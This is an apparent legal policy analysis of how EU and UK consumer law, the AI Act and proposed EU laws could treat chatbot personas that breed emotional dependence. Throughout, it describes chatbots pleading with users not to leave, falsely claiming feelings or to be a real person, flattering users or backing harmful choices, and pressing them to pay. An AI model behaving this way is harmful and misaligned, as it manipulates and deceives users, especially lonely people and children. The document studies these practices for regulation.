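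The European Commission has designated one chatbot under the Digital Services Act, ChatGPT, which it named a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service subject to the EU's strictest online safety rules. The dark-pattern ban in Article 25 covers platforms and not search engines, so this designation does not subject ChatGPT's persona to the ban.

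ChatGPT's DSA designation also requires OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks from its service by January 2027, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on the search function, whose 159.1 million EU users are only part of ChatGPT's audience. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess too. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI may have to examine whether ChatGPT's persona encourages emotional dependence.

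Chatbots inside social networks are more exposed. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source as saying the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. Meta's characters on Instagram are in a similar position to Grok.

Even on a platform, Article 25 does not apply to practices that the UCPD or EU data protection law already covers. Osborne Clarke considers the article's remaining scope quite limited and gives business-to-business platforms as an example. If a social network argues that its chatbot's pleading is not a commercial practice, it weakens the UCPD case against it but makes Article 25 easier to apply.

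It would probably also argue that Article 25 concerns interfaces, such as buttons and menus, whereas a persona acts through conversation. The DSA defines an interface as any software, including websites and apps, so a court could decide that generated replies are part of how the interface operates. The Commission can issue guidelines on particular dark patterns but had not done so by July 2025, according to Osborne Clarke. The Act's own examples are repeated requests, unequal prominence for different choices and difficult cancellation, all of which came from conventional on-screen interfaces.

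### The UK's version and its fines

The UK kept most of the directive's structure after leaving the EU. The current rules are in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and cover practices from 6 April 2025. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Unfair commercial practices guidance*, they preserve much of the scope and effect of the 2008 regulations they replaced. The arguments about false feelings and undue influence therefore largely apply in the UK too.

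The differences mostly favour users. The Act includes a person's circumstances among the causes of vulnerability, alongside age, health and credulity. Recent bereavement or isolation fits that wording more easily than "infirmity". The blacklist has 32 practices, and omitting material information from an invitation to purchase is also unlawful, whatever the effect on the customer. If the assistant names a product and its price in a friendly chat, the company can't excuse missing information by arguing that the customer would have bought it anyway.

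Enforcement has changed more than the definitions. The UK's CMA previously had to go to court, but it can now decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher. EU countries must set maximum fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, but this requirement covers only coordinated cross-border cases. Ashurst's *Mind the nudge* reports that the CMA has concentrated on urgency claims, scarcity claims and online pricing, and expects this to continue. Those practices are easier to prove than emotional pressure, because an investigator can check whether a countdown timer was false.

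### What authorities have enforced

No court or consumer authority in the EU or the UK appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's persona is an unfair commercial practice. The best-known European penalty against a companion chatbot company was imposed under data protection law.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people, including the chatbot's influence on users' moods. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for lacking a proper legal basis for using people's data, giving them an inadequate privacy notice and having no effective age check, even though Luka said minors could not use the app. Replika's persona helped to prompt the case, but the breaches would have been the same with a different persona.

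In June 2025 the AGCM opened a case under unfair-practices law against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, over unclear warnings that its chatbot could produce false information. It later closed the case in return for commitments to improve the warnings. The case shows that consumer authorities will treat a chatbot like any other product, but it concerned accuracy rather than the chatbot's persona.

Campaigners have tried to bring companion chatbots into the same system. The campaign group SAICC filed a complaint against Chai Research, the maker of Chai, and explains why in *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, written while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. SAICC's *Companionship without privacy* argues that companions' data protection failures also breach consumer law. If so, a consumer authority could act on facts like those in the Replika case. More recently, a law clinic at Sciences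 Po worked with BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, to test Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) links the risk of harm to features such as memory, emotional mirroring and constant availability, and identifies gaps in EU law.

*Compass Banca* also limits what an authority could order if it won a case. The Court held that an authority may impose a cooling-off period after finding a practice unfair, but only if no equally effective measure would interfere less with the trader's business. An order to stop a chatbot from pleading with customers who are cancelling should pass that test. An order to make the whole persona cold probably would not, unless the authority could show that nothing milder would work. Users harmed by an unfair practice must also have access to remedies such as compensation, a price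 reduction or an end to the contract. Someone who kept paying because a character begged them to could ask for their money back, but would have to persuade a court that the plea was why they stayed.

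## When does the EU AI Act forbid a persona as manipulative?

Consumer law protects people's decisions about products. The EU's AI Act also covers decisions unrelated to buying, such as whether to keep taking medication, but it forbids manipulation only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A persona can therefore break consumer law and still be lawful under the AI Act.

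Article 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains two relevant bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulating and deceiving anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting certain vulnerable people. Both bans apply to general assistants as well as companion chatbots. The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), which does not bind courts.

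For Article 5(1)(a) to apply, an authority must establish all of the following:

1. The AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, the person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
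4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

Subliminal techniques influence people without their conscious awareness, for example through images that flash by too quickly to notice. A voice or an avatar could carry such cues, but users can see ordinary chat text, so a ban on subliminal techniques alone would miss almost everything a chatbot writes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal referred to subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament had manipulative and deceptive ones added.

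The Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed or "objectively aim" to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. They typically exploit a person's mental biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. They don't have to be secret, because recital 29 of the Act includes influence that people notice but cannot control or resist. The Act is closer to Noggle, for whom open guilt-tripping can be manipulation, than to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who require something hidden. But "cannot resist" is a hard standard for a chatbot's plea to meet, since many people in the farewell experiment simply repeated that they were leaving.

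Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and undermining their choices. A chatbot that tells a user "I miss you" might be using such a technique. The Commission accepts that a chatbot's incidental errors may fall outside the ban, particularly if the company has warned users and built in safeguards. A company that trained its chatbot to claim feelings every day would have a weak defence on this ground. Telling users that they are talking to an AI reduces the risk of deception, but the Commission does not treat it as a complete defence.

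### Why intent is not required

Article 5(1)(a) covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not their objective, although the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have meant to manipulate. Under recital 29, the ban can apply even if the company did not intend significant harm, as long as the harm results from the manipulative practice. In this respect the ban works like product safety law, which applies to a dangerous product whatever its maker intended.

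The Commission extends this to techniques that a model learned without anyone intending it. A model may learn them from its training data, or because manipulation earns high scores in training based on human feedback. The ban could therefore apply to a company that rewarded replies for keeping people talking and ended up with a chatbot that manipulates users into staying when they try to leave. A court could still read "purposefully" more strictly.

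The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", if the company has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. A case could therefore depend on the company's testing records. Since the GPT-4o update, a company that released a sycophantic model without testing it would find it hard to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

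Companies are also not responsible for harm from outside causes that they could not foresee or control. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the company doesn't know about. The maker of a companion chatbot may struggle to use this defence, because users tell the chatbot about such events.

### A distorted decision

To be forbidden, the technique must substantially reduce someone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission says this ability includes understanding how the AI system may affect their behaviour. Users rarely know, for instance, that a company has tested which farewell keeps people online longest.

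As under the UCPD, authorities normally consider the average member of the group the system affects, but they may examine the effect on a specific person if the manipulation is highly personalised. They can act before anyone's behaviour has changed if they have good evidence that it is likely to change.

Experiments like the e-book study could provide that evidence. But a case based on that study would fail for lack of harm, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others.

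### Significant harm, including harm that builds up

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Act doesn't define "significant", so the Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission also counts cumulative effects, and notes that psychological harm may build up over time without being apparent at first. An authority could therefore assess a year of conversations together, even if none of them looks harmful alone. It could also act before the harm occurs, for example if a design is reasonably likely to lead to addiction-like behaviour.

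Two of the Commission's examples concern companion chatbots. In the first, an app uses human-like features and emotional cues to influence users' feelings and opinions. It makes them emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour that could lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to others. The Commission gives this as an example of psychological harm under the ban. In the second, a companion is made human-like and emotionally responsive to increase its appeal, and users become more engaged as a result. The Commission considers this companion lawful if it doesn't also manipulate or deceive users in a way that is likely to cause serious harm, such as "unhealthy attachment and dependency".

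Both apps could have the same voice, memory and warmth. They differ largely in what happens to their users, so a company can't establish that its persona is lawful just by reviewing the design before release. The examples also leave unclear whether dependence alone is enough for a prohibition. The prohibited app's dependent users are at risk of suicide, but the description of the lawful app lists dependence among the outcomes to avoid, which gives an authority some basis for treating it as a harm in itself.

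The Commission considers how many people are affected, but says the effect on individuals must always be material and significant, so a large number of users cannot make up for a trivial effect on each. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that an agreeable assistant might make people slightly less satisfied with their friends. If that happened to a hundred million people, the total effect could be large, but the Act would probably still not apply.

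### Does loneliness count as a vulnerability?

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". As in Article 5(1)(a), the ban applies only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely. But an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

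Loneliness is not on the list, and the Commission says it doesn't qualify as a social or economic situation, because anyone may experience it. The Commission takes this category to cover a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group. The examples in recital 29 are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities.

The Commission's reading is open to challenge. It includes temporary unemployment, which many people also experience at some point. It also treats the category as "socio-economic", whereas the Act says "social *or* economic". Severe isolation is a social situation in the ordinary sense. A court could accept that argument, although the recital's examples favour the Commission.

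Exploiting loneliness can still breach Article 5(1)(a). It may also strengthen a case under Article 5(1)(b) if the user is vulnerable for another reason. The Commission notes that many older people are isolated, which a system may exploit to manipulate them more effectively. A long-term mental illness can count as a disability, so Article 5(1)(b) could cover a chatbot that exploits a user's illness, whether or not the user is lonely.

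Children have the clearest protection. The Commission considers them particularly prone to forming attachments to AI, and gives the example of a human-like system that simulates emotional responses to them. Such a system can foster unhealthy attachment, manipulate how long they use it and distort their understanding of real relationships, which may lead to anxiety and dependency. The Commission recommends precaution where the evidence is uncertain, so the lack of trials with children may be less of an obstacle than a similar gap would be in a case about adults.

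### The room for lawful persuasion

The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. The Commission considers persuasion lawful when it is open about the system's aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to choose. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason, so a friendly manner is allowed. Recital 29 also protects common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising.

The Commission gives examples of selling that goes too far. In one, a chatbot exploits users' emotional dependency in advertisements to push them into significantly harmful financial decisions. In another, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls the second practice manipulation, though it would breach the ban only if the harm were significant.

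Companies that comply with consumer and data protection law are less likely to violate the AI Act's ban on manipulation. This offers limited guidance on personas, because consumer law's requirements for them are also unsettled.

### Testing the four behaviours

The hypothetical assistant's warmth is lawful in itself, as the example of the permitted companion shows, but its readiness to agree is riskier. The Commission says that a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise without rest or water would fall under the ban even if the company never intended this, provided that serious harm was foreseeable and the company had not taken appropriate precautions. An assistant that supports a user's plan to stop taking essential medication could also meet every condition for the ban. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training for warmth increased errors most on medical questions,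 so a company can hardly claim that it had no warning of this risk.

The assistant's claim that it has feelings may be deceptive but is hard to connect to a particular harmful decision by an adult. A chatbot that insists it is a real woman and gives the user an address, as Meta's did, is a much stronger case. The lie is about whom the user is dealing with, and it could easily lead them to take a trip they wouldn't otherwise take. An authority would still have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely.

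Pleading with users not to leave is the persona behaviour that best fits the idea of a manipulative technique. But in the farewell experiment, a needy reply kept people for less than half a minute longer, which falls far short of significant harm. An authority would have a stronger case if it presented the plea as part of a design that makes users dependent over months.

The paid upgrade or sponsored product causes too little harm for the ban to apply if the user loses only an ordinary monthly fee. The ban could apply if the assistant kept pressing a dependent user to spend money they couldn't afford, or recommended a sponsor's useless treatment for a serious illness.

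An authority can assess the four behaviours together, because the Act prohibits placing a harmful *AI system* on the market and the Commission recognises that techniques can be more powerful in combination. A warm assistant that claims to love the user, begs them to stay and then asks for money is more likely to break the law than any one of its messages would be on its own.

### Is the harm threshold too high?

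SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC argue that Article 5 does little about companion chatbots, because it defines manipulative practices poorly and its requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. They want the Act to recognise damage from dependency and emotional manipulation even when there is no physical harm. The Commission's guidelines already include purely psychological harm, so proving that harm is a bigger obstacle than the definition. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) also describes the article's scope as limited.

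Krook is concerned that a chatbot can reinforce someone's bad mood over months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. He accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates, but thinks it is unlikely to prevent this kind.

The need to prove causation supports his view. Suppose someone becomes depressed after using a companion chatbot for a year. The authority must show that a specific technique changed a decision the user made, and that this decision led to the depression. The company will reply that the user was already unhappy and turned to the chatbot for comfort. The year-long survey of Character.AI users can't rule out that explanation. The randomised trials can, but most of them lasted a month or less and found small average effects or none.

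An authority doesn't need to prove harm to a particular user if it can show that the design is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots put more people in a "dependency" profile. This is useful evidence of a predictable risk, but an authority would still have to show that the profile leads to significant harm.

The main argument for a high threshold is that Article 5 takes products off the market and carries the Act's highest fines. The Commission concludes that authorities should interpret it narrowly. A vague ban on emotional influence could deter companies from offering chatbot companions that people enjoy and that sometimes relieve loneliness. The Commission also points out that consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so it can address manipulation that does less harm.

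This is a good reason not to ban every companion that makes users fond of it. It is a weaker answer for people whom a persona has harmed gradually, because consumer law requires a link to a transactional decision and authorities have barely used it against personas. The threshold also gives companies little incentive to study long-term effects, since their own findings could provide the missing proof of harm.

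### The 2026 amendments and who enforces the ban

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, left both manipulation bans unchanged, including their threshold of significant harm. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent. These new bans have applied since 2 December 2026 and do not require separate proof of significant harm.

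The Omnibus matters more for personas because it changed who enforces the Act. Originally, national market surveillance authorities, which check product safety, were to do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most chatbots whose developer also made the underlying model, and for those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets both descriptions. A companion app that runs on another company's model generally remains with the national authorities.

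An assessment of ChatGPT would start with the risk assessment that OpenAI must produce under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office can also investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint from anyone affected. If a national authority asks it to examine a chatbot, the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

Its investigative powers suit these cases well. It can inspect a company's premises, order the company to preserve documents, and demand access to the AI system and explanations of how the system works. It could therefore obtain the system prompts, training records and retention tests that outside researchers rarely see.

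The AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports no formal enforcement action under Article 5 by April 2026. The Act's general rules on market surveillance only began to apply that August, a year and a half after the ban did.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 7% is €14 million, so the maximum fine is €35 million, or 17.5% of its turnover.

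Small and medium-sized companies get the *lower* of the two figures, so a companion app with a turnover of €10 million would face a fine of at most €700,000. The European Union extended similar relief to slightly larger companies in the Omnibus, but not for breaches of Article 5. The company with a turnover of €200 million would therefore still face the €35 million ceiling, even if it counted as one of these slightly larger companies.

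The AI Office can also order a company to change its chatbot or withdraw it from the market. Or it can accept the company's promises, make them binding and close the case, as Italy's consumer authority did with DeepSeek. A company accused of making its users dependent might readily agree to stop its chatbot from pleading with users who say goodbye if that closed the case. This would help users quickly, but it wouldn't settle how much emotional harm the Act requires before it forbids a persona.

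## What would the proposed Digital Fairness Act and KIDS Act change?

In autumn 2026 the European Commission proposed two regulations that would address engineered personas more directly than current consumer law or the AI Act does. Neither can become law until the European Parliament and the Council of member state governments agree on a text, and either body may seek changes to the provisions described here.

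The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September to protect under-18s online. On 11 November, it proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) to replace the UCPD. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the DFA would keep the UCPD's general ban, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and its blacklist. The arguments about false feelings and undue influence would therefore still apply. The new rules are mainly in Chapter III, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that any breach of that chapter would automatically be unfair under Article 5(4)(c). An authority that proved a breach would not also have to show a lack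 of professional diligence.

### When the chatbot sells nothing

Most of a persona's messages don't sell anything. The company earns money later, from renewals, advertising or data, so it can currently argue that a plea that keeps someone chatting for another minute doesn't affect a transactional decision.

Article 3(3) of the DFA would end that argument. It would make continuing to use a service a transactional decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. It would also weaken the company's objection that a comforting manner has nothing to do with commerce, because a manner the company has tuned to keep people in the chat would be directly related to a transactional decision.

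Existing research would then be more useful to an authority. The farewell experiment, for example, measured how much longer people kept chatting. Under the UCPD, that is at best indirect evidence about purchases or renewals, but under Article 3(3) it would be direct evidence about the protected decision. The same applies to a company's own retention tests. The Commission already counts lost time in its estimate that the DFA could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*.

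Making a chatbot engaging would remain lawful, since helpful answers also keep people chatting. Under the rules carried over from the UCPD, an authority would still have to show that the company misled users, pressured them or fell short of professional diligence. The fear-of-missing-out reply relies on curiosity, so it might still fall outside the rules on aggressive practices.

### Who counts as vulnerable

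Article 5(3) would change the UCPD's list of causes of vulnerability, which are infirmity, age and credulity. It would replace infirmity with disability and add any specific misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category.

The new wording requires a circumstance grave enough to impair the user's judgment. It would easily cover a user whose wife died last month, but might not cover someone who feels lonely most evenings. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that being vulnerable is apparently "no longer enough". She argues that loneliness, exhaustion or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can observe these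 weaknesses and adapt to them.

Her criticism has some force, because under the Commission's 2021 guidance vulnerability can already depend on a person's situation. The DFA would make that idea binding but add a test of seriousness. But the new wording doesn't require the misfortune to come from outside the chat. An authority could argue that severe emotional dependence on a companion is itself a circumstance that impairs judgment, which would help the customer who became vulnerable only after months of use.

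### Manipulative interfaces and the new blacklist

Article 10(1) would forbid traders to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording comes from the dark-pattern ban in the Digital Services Act, which does not cover most chatbots because it applies only to online platforms. Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface, including a company that offers only private conversations with its own model. Unlike the AI Act, it has no threshold of significant harm.

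Companies could still make two arguments. The first is that a persona is conversation, not interface, which they can already argue under the Digital Services Act. The verb "operate" helps the authority answer this, because a company operates its app partly by generating replies. The second relies on the word "otherwise", which implies that deception and manipulation are themselves ways of distorting economic behaviour. If a court agrees, an authority would have to show some effect on users' decisions even when a message is plainly manipulative. Article 3(3) would make that effect easier to show, provided the court counts continued use as economic behaviour.

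A new part of the blacklist would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal names three of them: fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) adds free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions. A persona fits some of these better than others:

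- **Fake notifications.** A companion app that announced a message from the character when there was none would breach this ban. A notification that says "I've been thinking about you" is harder to classify, because the message exists and only the thinking is false.
- **Repeated attempts to reverse a decision.** This is the closest match for a chatbot that pleads with a user who is cancelling, but one plea isn't repetition. The audit of companion apps recorded only the first reply to each goodbye, so an authority would need longer transcripts.
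- **Complicated refusals.** A company could breach this ban by making users argue with the character before it shows them how to cancel or decline an offer.
- **Free trials that become paid.** The breach would usually lie in the billing, whatever the character's manner, although a character that assured the user there was nothing to pay would make it worse.

The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) also mentions false claims that a product is almost sold out. A character could easily make such a claim in a chat, and it would be simple to disprove. All these practices are familiar from ordinary websites and shops. A single guilt-inducing farewell would fall outside all of them, so an authority would probably have to challenge it under Article 10's general ban.

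The Commission could fill such gaps under Article 10(3), which would let it add or modify banned patterns through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers given by the main law. At present only the legislature can change the blacklist. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over this power, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council, and a new absolute ban might count as an essential element.

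Sibony and colleagues call the DFA's title a misnomer, since it would govern unfair practices in shops as well as online. They also want the Commission to be able to amend the whole blacklist by delegated act, not only the digital part. This matters for personas because some of the older entries come close to covering them. One bans telling customers that the trader's livelihood is at risk. Without the wider power, the Commission could not extend that ban to a character that says "they'll delete me if you cancel". It could add a similar entry to the digital part, but the law would then have two overlapping bans on appeals to pity.

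### An off switch for the relationship

According to Domínguez de Olazábal, Article 17, on addictive design, treats "certain AI interactions" as features that can lead to compulsive or excessive use, alongside autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily use. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the leaked draft, describes the AI element as systems that simulate interpersonal relationships to prolong interaction. It is unclear from this press summary whether the company must have intended to prolong the chat, but the description suggests that a friendly tone alone would not bring a chatbot under the article.

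The main duty is to let users turn such features off. This is harder for a persona than for autoplay, because a persona has no single part to disable. On a narrow reading, users could turn off pleas, teasers and messages claiming that the character missed them, and keep the rest of the personality. On a broad reading, they could turn off the whole simulated relationship and keep a plain assistant.

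Either version seems technically feasible. A company can use a different system prompt or train a second style, and Kirk and colleagues showed that developers can adjust relationship-seeking behaviour by degrees. The switch might not work perfectly, because some human-like behaviour comes from training that the company doesn't fully control. For a companion app, the broad version would also remove most of what the customer is paying for.

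People who enjoy the relationship have little reason to use the switch. It is more promising for users in the trial's "dependency" profile, who liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder when conversations ended. They might want to turn the relationship off but find it hard. A character could make it harder by begging them not to, but Article 29 would probably forbid that because it bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with Chapter III.

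The Commission considered a stronger rule that would have turned off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. This was among the options officials were examining in early 2025, according to an account of lobbying over the DFA published by BHRRC, a human rights organisation. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that the Commission's impact assessment rejected the default-off rule partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that consumer commissioner Michael McGrath presents the DFA as offering "more choice and control for consumers".

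Digital rights groups find this too weak. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had called on the Commission to require companies to turn off features that encourage people to spend time or money. It also proposed that the law presume a design unfair if it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling. That would cover a companion that ignores goodbyes. Domínguez de Olazábal predicts a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing controls that irritate people until someone proposes weakening the law. She also worries that companies will use the switch to defend manipulation, and wants the DFA to make clear that a feature can be unlawful even if users can turn it off.

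She cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of those who supported action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. This figure is weak evidence of what the public wants because it leaves out everyone who opposed action. The better argument is that people tend to keep default settings, so the default will determine what most users experience.

Off by default would probably make the most difference in general assistants, because most of the people in Kirk and colleagues' British survey who used AI for companionship or support used those. Someone who opens a general assistant to plan a holiday hasn't asked for a companion, whereas someone who downloads Replika has, and an opt-in would only add one more click. The Commission could have required off by default for general assistants without disrupting companion apps much.

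### Fines and timing

The Commission could itself investigate and fine companies for infringements that are widespread across the EU. This is a main reason for replacing the directive with a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog puts the maximum fine in these cases at 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For the companion company with a turnover of €200 million, that is €12 million, about a third of the €35 million maximum under the AI Act. Unlike under the AI Act, however, an authority would not have to prove significant harm.

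In coordinated cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. If the same company made €50 million of its turnover in those countries, the maximum fine would be at least €2 million.

The DFA would apply twelve months after it enters into force. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it, and even if they adopted it immediately, companies would have until the end of 2027 to comply. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes twelve months as short for redesigning interfaces across the whole consumer internet. Changing a persona may also require retraining and retesting the model.

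### Chatbots that children use

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would stop children under 15 from opening their own social media accounts. Dreyer notes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that this age limit has dominated press coverage, although the proposal has over 40 articles and also covers games, app stores and chatbots. For chatbots, the Commission chose design rules, whereas the European Parliament called in November 2025 for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

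Some children already confide in general assistants. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' answers suggested 26%. Of the generative AI users in this age group, 14% said they confided in it. The 14% figure comes from a small part of the sample, but it supports the decision to cover more than dedicated companions.

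Article 14 applies to AI companions and to "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. Providers must avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Providers of both kinds of chatbot have the same duties, so a company would gain little by calling its companion an assistant.

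Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Article 14 is narrower, since it permits emotional engagement, and even a simulated relationship, unless dependence is a likely result. According to Roeingh, the difficult cases arise when regular use turns into reliance, such as when the chatbot acts upset at a goodbye, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people.

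He also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly mention model training, even though training can make a chatbot agreeable and human-like. This gap may matter less than it seems, because the duty covers the system's behaviour and a provider would have to correct a clingy persona whatever its cause. An express rule on training could still help by making companies examine what they reward before the behaviour appears.

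Further rules cover chatbots inside social networks, video-sharing platforms and games. Companies could not activate these chatbots automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them. Dreyer notes that messaging services fall outside the proposal's definition of a social network. Meta's characters in WhatsApp might therefore be exempt from these rules, although Article 14 would still govern how they behave.

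The KIDS Act could affect adults too. Dreyer describes a principle that services should apply their design duties to all users by default. An adult whose age the company hasn't established could then get the children's version of a persona, with no simulated relationship. For general assistants, this might have nearly the same effect as the off-by-default rule that the Commission rejected in the DFA.

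### Should a chatbot forget what a child told it?

By default, Article 14(1)(b) would stop a chatbot from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, or any analysis of it. The reasons given in the proposal's recital 32 are that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns of interaction.

The Commission anticipated the objection that memory can protect a child, and the proposal makes an exception for information necessary for safety. Roeingh illustrates the objection with a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day to a chatbot that has no record of them.

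The exception would be hard to apply because nobody knows in advance which remarks will matter. A cautious company might store and analyse everything in case some of it proves relevant, and would then hold the same sensitive record that recital 32 is meant to prevent. One solution would be to keep a short safety record that can trigger a helpline referral or a more careful reply, but can't be used to make the character seem to know the child well. Regulators would have to check that the company used the record only for safety.

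The research supports the privacy reason for limiting memory more than the idea that memory creates attachment. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial, memory led adults to disclose more but not to feel closer to the chatbot. If children respond similarly, the memory limit would reduce what companies learn about them without making the persona much less attractive. It would also prevent a chatbot used for homework from building on what a pupil had found difficult the week before.

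### Testing for dependence before release

Providers would have to assess the risks before they release a chatbot. Testers can quickly find out whether a model gives dangerous instructions, but a user's dependence on it may take months to develop, through conversations that each look harmless. Roeingh adds that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

The most direct test would be to give children the persona for several months and see who becomes dependent, but that would be hard to justify ethically, so companies would have to rely on indirect evidence. They could simulate long conversations with child users and count how often the chatbot pleads, claims to be irreplaceable or discourages friendships. They could also run trials with adults, as Kirk and colleagues did for four weeks. Neither method measures dependence in children. But the standard in Article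 14 is what is "likely", so a regulator could fault a company that saw frequent pleading in its simulations and released the chatbot anyway.

Monitoring after release could catch what these tests miss. However, the proposal exempts micro and small enterprises from this monitoring, even though a small company can have many young users and its size is a poor indicator of how attached they might become.

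The children's rights network Eurochild welcomes both proposals but says parts of the DFA need further scrutiny. In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, published before the DFA, Galissaire (2026) notes that the DFA was expected to address many of the same designs as the KIDS Act. A company whose persona is used by both children and adults could need an off switch under one act and a different default under the other.

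### The four behaviours under the proposals

The hypothetical assistant's warmth would remain lawful for adults, though users might be able to turn it down. The DFA's new rules would mostly not cover its readiness to agree, unless the agreement was part of a simulated relationship or misled someone about a purchase. An off switch that only made the assistant sound colder would not help much, because Cheng and colleagues found that agreement affected people's judgment whether the tone was warm or neutral. Constant agreement is riskier for the company when the user is a minor. Roeingh observes that consistently empathic and agreeable replies can make a chatbot feel like a friend even if it never calls itself one.

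If the assistant tells an adult that it misses them, the misleading-practice rules would apply much as they do now, possibly with an off switch added. Telling a child the same thing comes much closer to what Article 14 forbids, particularly if the assistant does it every day.

The DFA would make the most difference for chatbots that plead with users to stay when they say goodbye. An authority would no longer need to connect the plea to a payment or cancellation, and it could rely on the general ban in Article 10 if the plea was manipulative but not aggressive. A chatbot that acts upset whenever a minor leaves would be among the clearest warning signs of a breach.

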